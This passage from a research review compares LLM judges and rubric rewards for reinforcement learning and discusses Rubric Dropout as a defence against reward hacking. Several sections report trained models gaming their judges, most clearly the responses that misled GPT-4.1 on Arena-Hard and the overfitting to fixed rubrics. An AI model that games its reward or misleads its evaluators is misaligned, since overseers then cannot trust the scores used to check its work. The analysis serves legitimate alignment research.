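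However, accuracy is measured differently for each kind of verdict. A true-or-false verdict counts as right if it matches the majority of three larger models. A rating gets partial credit based on its distance from their average, so a 6 where the average is 8 counts as 80% accurate. With a true-or-false verdict, the judge would score 100% on the same answer if it and all three models agreed that the answer met the criterion. The fall in accuracy may therefore come partly from the change of measure.

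Zhang and colleagues say ratings help because they produce fewer ties, and GRPO can't learn from answers with equal rewards. With four equally weighted criteria, true-or-false verdicts allow five possible rewards, while ratings allow 41. Under the standard procedure, 26% to 38% of answer pairs received identical rewards, and ratings lowered that share in every setting.

In the researchers' own results, ties don't seem to be the whole explanation. When Qwen2.5-3B gave its verdict before its critique, ties became more common in all four settings, yet the trained models scored higher in all eight comparisons. In one setting with GPT-OSS-20B, leaving out the critique raised the share of tied pairs from 35% to 69%, and 39% of groups had no differences to learn from. The resulting model still scored slightly higher on both medical tests. A judge can avoid ties by giving equally good answers different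 scores at random, but the model learns nothing useful from those differences.

Giving the verdict before the critique improved both judging and training, at least with the small judge. GPT-OSS-20B gained almost nothing on average. A likely reason for the improvement is that a weak judge writes a mistaken critique and then follows it. When the verdict comes first, the critique can't influence the score, but people can still read it.

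Checking all the criteria in one call is much cheaper but made the judges less accurate in seven of eight settings. The 3-billion-parameter judge became more lenient, especially on criteria in the early and middle parts of the list. On science questions, the share of tied pairs rose from 33% to 57% for one trained model and from 26% to 64% for the other. The larger judge was much less affected. Yang and colleagues also used a single call to check every criterion with GPT-4o mini, which may have contributed to GPT-4o mini's leniency.

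Most of these effects are small, and some didn't replicate with a larger model. When Qwen2.5-7B was both the judge and the trained model, giving the verdict first raised scores on three of four tests but lowered the fourth by 3.5 points, more than the three gains combined. The final grader is also from the same model family as GPT-OSS-20B, so it may share some of that judge's preferences.

### Using the judge without training

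A developer can also use a judge to improve answers without changing the model's weights. The simplest way is to generate several answers and keep the one the judge scores highest. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, choosing from 4 answers raised the average score by 7.8 points and choosing from 40 raised it by 17.2. The chosen answers beat a single answer in all 32 settings.

Selection optimizes against the judge less strongly than training does, because it doesn't change how the model writes. It can still pick the one answer in 40 that happens to exploit a flaw in the judge, but it doesn't teach the model to produce more answers like it. However, it requires generating and judging many answers for every new question.

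The judge could also suggest improvements, which the model then used to revise its answer once. This raised the score in all eight settings, by 1.1 to 22.8 points. In a third method, beam search, the judge scored unfinished answers and the model continued only the most promising. This was less reliable. Llama 3.1 8B scored 55.1 on science questions with a single ordinary answer, but only 40.5 with the smallest search guided by GPT-OSS-20B. Unfinished answers may not contain enough information for the judge to score them well.

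In all three methods, the judge was given the same criteria as the final grader. The gains therefore show what a judge can do with a good rubric for each question, and someone still has to write those rubrics.

### Judges that reason and judges that don't

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares judges that reason before scoring with judges that give only a score. GPT-OSS-120B served as the ideal grader, labelling the training data and later grading the trained models. The team trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to predict its scores on a scale from 0 to 9.

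The judges without reasoning learned the scores by supervised fine-tuning. The others first learned to imitate GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning, then went through GRPO with this reward for a predicted score $\hat{s}$ when the label is $s$:

$$r = 1 - \frac{(\hat{s}-s)^2}{81}$$

An unusable score received a reward of −1. Unlike SciRM's reward, this one gave almost full credit for a near miss. An error of one point received 0.99, and the largest possible error received 0. The GRPO stage mainly helped the judges produce usable output, cutting malformed responses from 5–10% to under 1%.

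On a fixed test set, trained judges with and without reasoning agreed with GPT-OSS-120B to a similar degree, but they had very different effects when used to train other models. Models trained by judges without reasoning received ever higher rewards from those judges, while their scores from GPT-OSS-120B eventually fell. Models trained by reasoning judges received high scores from both their judges and GPT-OSS-120B. For Llama 3.1 8B, training with a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge led to higher GPT-OSS-120B scores than training with a 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning.

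But the high scores didn't mean better answers, because the models trained by reasoning judges had learned to write responses that misled language-model judges. These responses also misled GPT-4.1, which had no part in the training. On the creative-writing questions of Arena-Hard, a chatbot benchmark, GPT-4.1 preferred the small trained Llama model's responses to those of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time, which placed the Llama model above much stronger ones. Early experiments had produced responses written to win high scores, so the team had already added a rule against them to the grading prompt.

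A judge that closely imitates a stronger grader can therefore pass on that grader's weaknesses. A second language model may share those weaknesses, so it isn't always an adequate check. In this study, people had to read the responses to see what had happened.

Several variations help explain why the reasoning judges had this effect. Training them with GRPO alone, as SciRM was trained, worked less well than first having them imitate GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning. Longer reasoning gave higher final scores. Giving non-reasoning judges GPT-OSS-120B's rubrics didn't make them as effective as the reasoning judges. All of these comparisons measure success by GPT-OSS-120B's scores, so they show what makes a judge a faithful substitute for that grader, not what makes a model write better.

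To reduce ties, Liu and colleagues used the judge's expected score as the reward. If the judge assigns a 60% probability to a score of 7 and 40% to a score of 8, the reward is 7.4. This takes less compute than averaging repeated judgments, but it requires access to the judge's probabilities.

Training a writing model with a reasoning judge is expensive. The longest runs used 32 A100s for the writing model and another 32 for the judge, for about 120 hours. That is 7,680 GPU-hours, over 100 times as many as training SciRM took, and would cost about $8,400 at the cheapest rental price given earlier, with half of that going to the judge.

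### What happens when the grader or the rubric changes

*Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), which presents a software package for grading with rubrics, also reports a small training run checked with a second judge. The run trained Qwen3-4B to follow detailed instructions, with Gemini 3 Flash supplying the rewards for about $12. On 81 validation prompts, the model's average score from Gemini rose by 0.039, from 0.756 to 0.795. When GPT-5.4 mini graded new responses from the original and trained models, the gain was 0.023 and no longer statistically significant (p = 0.24).

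The evidence is too weak to conclude that part of the gain appeared only because Gemini was the judge. The published effect sizes imply standard errors of about 0.017 for the first gain and 0.020 for the second, so the difference of 0.016 between them could easily be chance. Rao and Callison-Burch also chose the best of ten saved versions of the model using the same 81 prompts, which tends to exaggerate the first gain. Having both judges grade the same responses to new prompts would show how much of the gain depends on the judge.

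Changing the rubric had a much larger effect in *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), which trained Qwen3.5-27B to write missing sections of scientific papers. Ordinary generated rubrics were useless because they always scored the model's section above the published one. The researchers therefore had a language model repeatedly revise its instructions for writing rubrics until the published sections scored higher. They trained the writing model on these rubrics, then developed a second round of rubrics aimed at the newly trained model's faults, and later a third.

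Qwen3.8, a 2.4-trillion-parameter model, judged the sections during training. GPT-5.6 measured the results on a scale where the published human sections score 10.

| Writing model | Round 1 rubrics | Round 2 rubrics | Round 3 rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 8.1 | 10.4 | 8.4 |
| Trained on round 1 | 11.0 | 7.0 | 8.4 |
| Trained on rounds 1 and 2 | 11.3 | 10.4 | 9.6 |

After the first round of training, the model beat the human authors on the rubrics it had trained on, but its score on the second set of rubrics fell to 7.0, from 10.4 before training. The second set was designed to find the trained model's faults, which explains a low score, but the drop means that training had introduced some of those faults. The second round of training removed them but didn't raise the score above 10.4. The best evidence of real improvement is the rise from 8.4 to 9.6 on the third set, which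 the team never used for training.

In blind comparisons using papers they had written themselves, the researchers also preferred the trained model's sections to the original model's 16 times out of 18. A separate model trained to continue stories won 19 of 20 comparisons. These tests are small and the method's developers did the judging, but such lopsided results are unlikely to be chance.

Even so, the story model changed in ways its rubric score didn't reflect. Its sentences grew from an average of 13 words to 27, while the human writers averaged 17. When Li and colleagues added a simple program that rewarded human-like sentence lengths, punctuation and paragraphing, the average fell to 20 words and the rubric score stayed at 8.2. A program can measure such features exactly, so there is little reason to use a judge for them.

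Good rubrics also didn't make up for a weak judge. When Qwen3.5-27B applied the learned rubrics to stories, it scored machine writing above the human originals, while stronger judges scored the originals higher. Qwen3.5-27B is more than three times the size of the small judges most groups train, so a 7-billion-parameter judge would need careful checking before anyone used it to train a fiction-writing model.

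The same caution applies to R3 and Rubric-ARM. Anugraha and colleagues suggest using R3 as a reward signal for training other models. R3 imitates DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, so DeepSeek-R1 would be a poor choice of grader for a model trained this way. Rubric-ARM's accuracy was measured on answers that had not been optimized to score well with it. For either judge, a higher score from the judge used in training would show that the model had learned to score well with that judge. Only an independent grader or human readers could show that the writing had improved.

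### Dropping criteria at random

Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, describe reward hacking as overfitting to one fixed rubric. Yang and colleagues' remedy is to change the rubric slightly at every step. Their method, Rubric Dropout, leaves out a random share of the criteria each time it calculates a reward. If $s_k$ is 1 when an answer meets criterion $k$ and 0 otherwise, $w_k$ is the criterion's weight, and $m_k$ is 1 for criteria that stay and 0 for those left out, the reward is

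$$R = \frac{\sum_k m_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k m_k w_k}$$

The method scores all answers to the same question on the same criteria, so that one answer can't beat another just because it was scored on easier criteria. At least three criteria always remain. The judge still checks the full list, so the method requires no extra judging.

Randomly leaving out criteria is meant to make shortcuts less dependable. Suppose two answers each lead their group by 4 points, one through a single criterion and the other through four criteria worth 1 point each. If every criterion has a 50% chance of being left out, both leads average 2 points, but the first answer loses its whole lead half the time and the second only one time in 16. Because the average reward is the same for both, this doesn't prove that the model will learn the shortcut less. Yang and colleagues offer it only as an intuition.

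The table gives Claude's average score late in training, between steps 400 and 600, with GPT-4o mini as the training judge.

| Model | Medical, no dropout | 30% | 50% | Science, no dropout | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

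Dropout helped in 11 of 12 comparisons and made no difference in the other. The training judge's scores couldn't have revealed the improvement. At step 600 on science questions, the training judge, GPT-4o mini, found that the 8-billion-parameter model met 89.5% of criteria when trained without dropout and 88.3% when trained with 50% dropout. Claude's figures were 46.0% without dropout and 53.4% with it. The gains were largest on criteria that required comparisons, limitations or an assessment of impact, which are hard to satisfy with a template.

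The medical gains are less certain because nearly every result comes from a single training run. When the team repeated one medical setting, the 4-billion-parameter model with 50% dropout, the score fell from the 26.2 shown in the table to 23.1, slightly below the model without dropout. This 3-point gap between identical set-ups is as large as any medical gain in the table. Such variation also makes the best dropout rate unclear. In a wider test on the 8-billion-parameter medical model, rates from 20% to 50% scored 28.5 to 30.1 and 60% scored 27.7, all within 3 points of one another. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the answers, instead of dropping any, scored 27.0.

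Rubrics often contain near-duplicates, which weaken dropout. If two criteria ask for the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, both disappear only a quarter of the time. Block dropout groups criteria with similar wording and drops them together. It scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout in all six combinations of model size and subject. However, the 2.8-point gain comes from a medical setting that was repeated, and it compares only the second runs. In the first runs, block dropout scored 1.1 points lower. The grouping can also miss duplicates. In one printed rubric about a childhood elbow injury, two criteria that both require the answer to give the peak age as 2 to 3 years ended up in different groups.

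Dropout slows the decline but doesn't stop it. On science questions, Claude's score for the 8-billion-parameter model fell 16 points from its peak with 50% dropout and 21.5 points without it. The best version saved during training without dropout scored 67.5, while the late average with dropout was 57.4. Anyone who can afford occasional checks by a stronger judge would therefore do better to stop training when that judge's score peaks. Claude costs at least 20 times as much per token as GPT-4o mini, but it only has to grade a sample every 20 steps.

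The method also needs a long rubric. Yang and colleagues' training questions averaged nearly 30 criteria each. A judge like SciRM scores one aspect at a time, so there is nothing to drop unless developers combine several aspects into a single reward.
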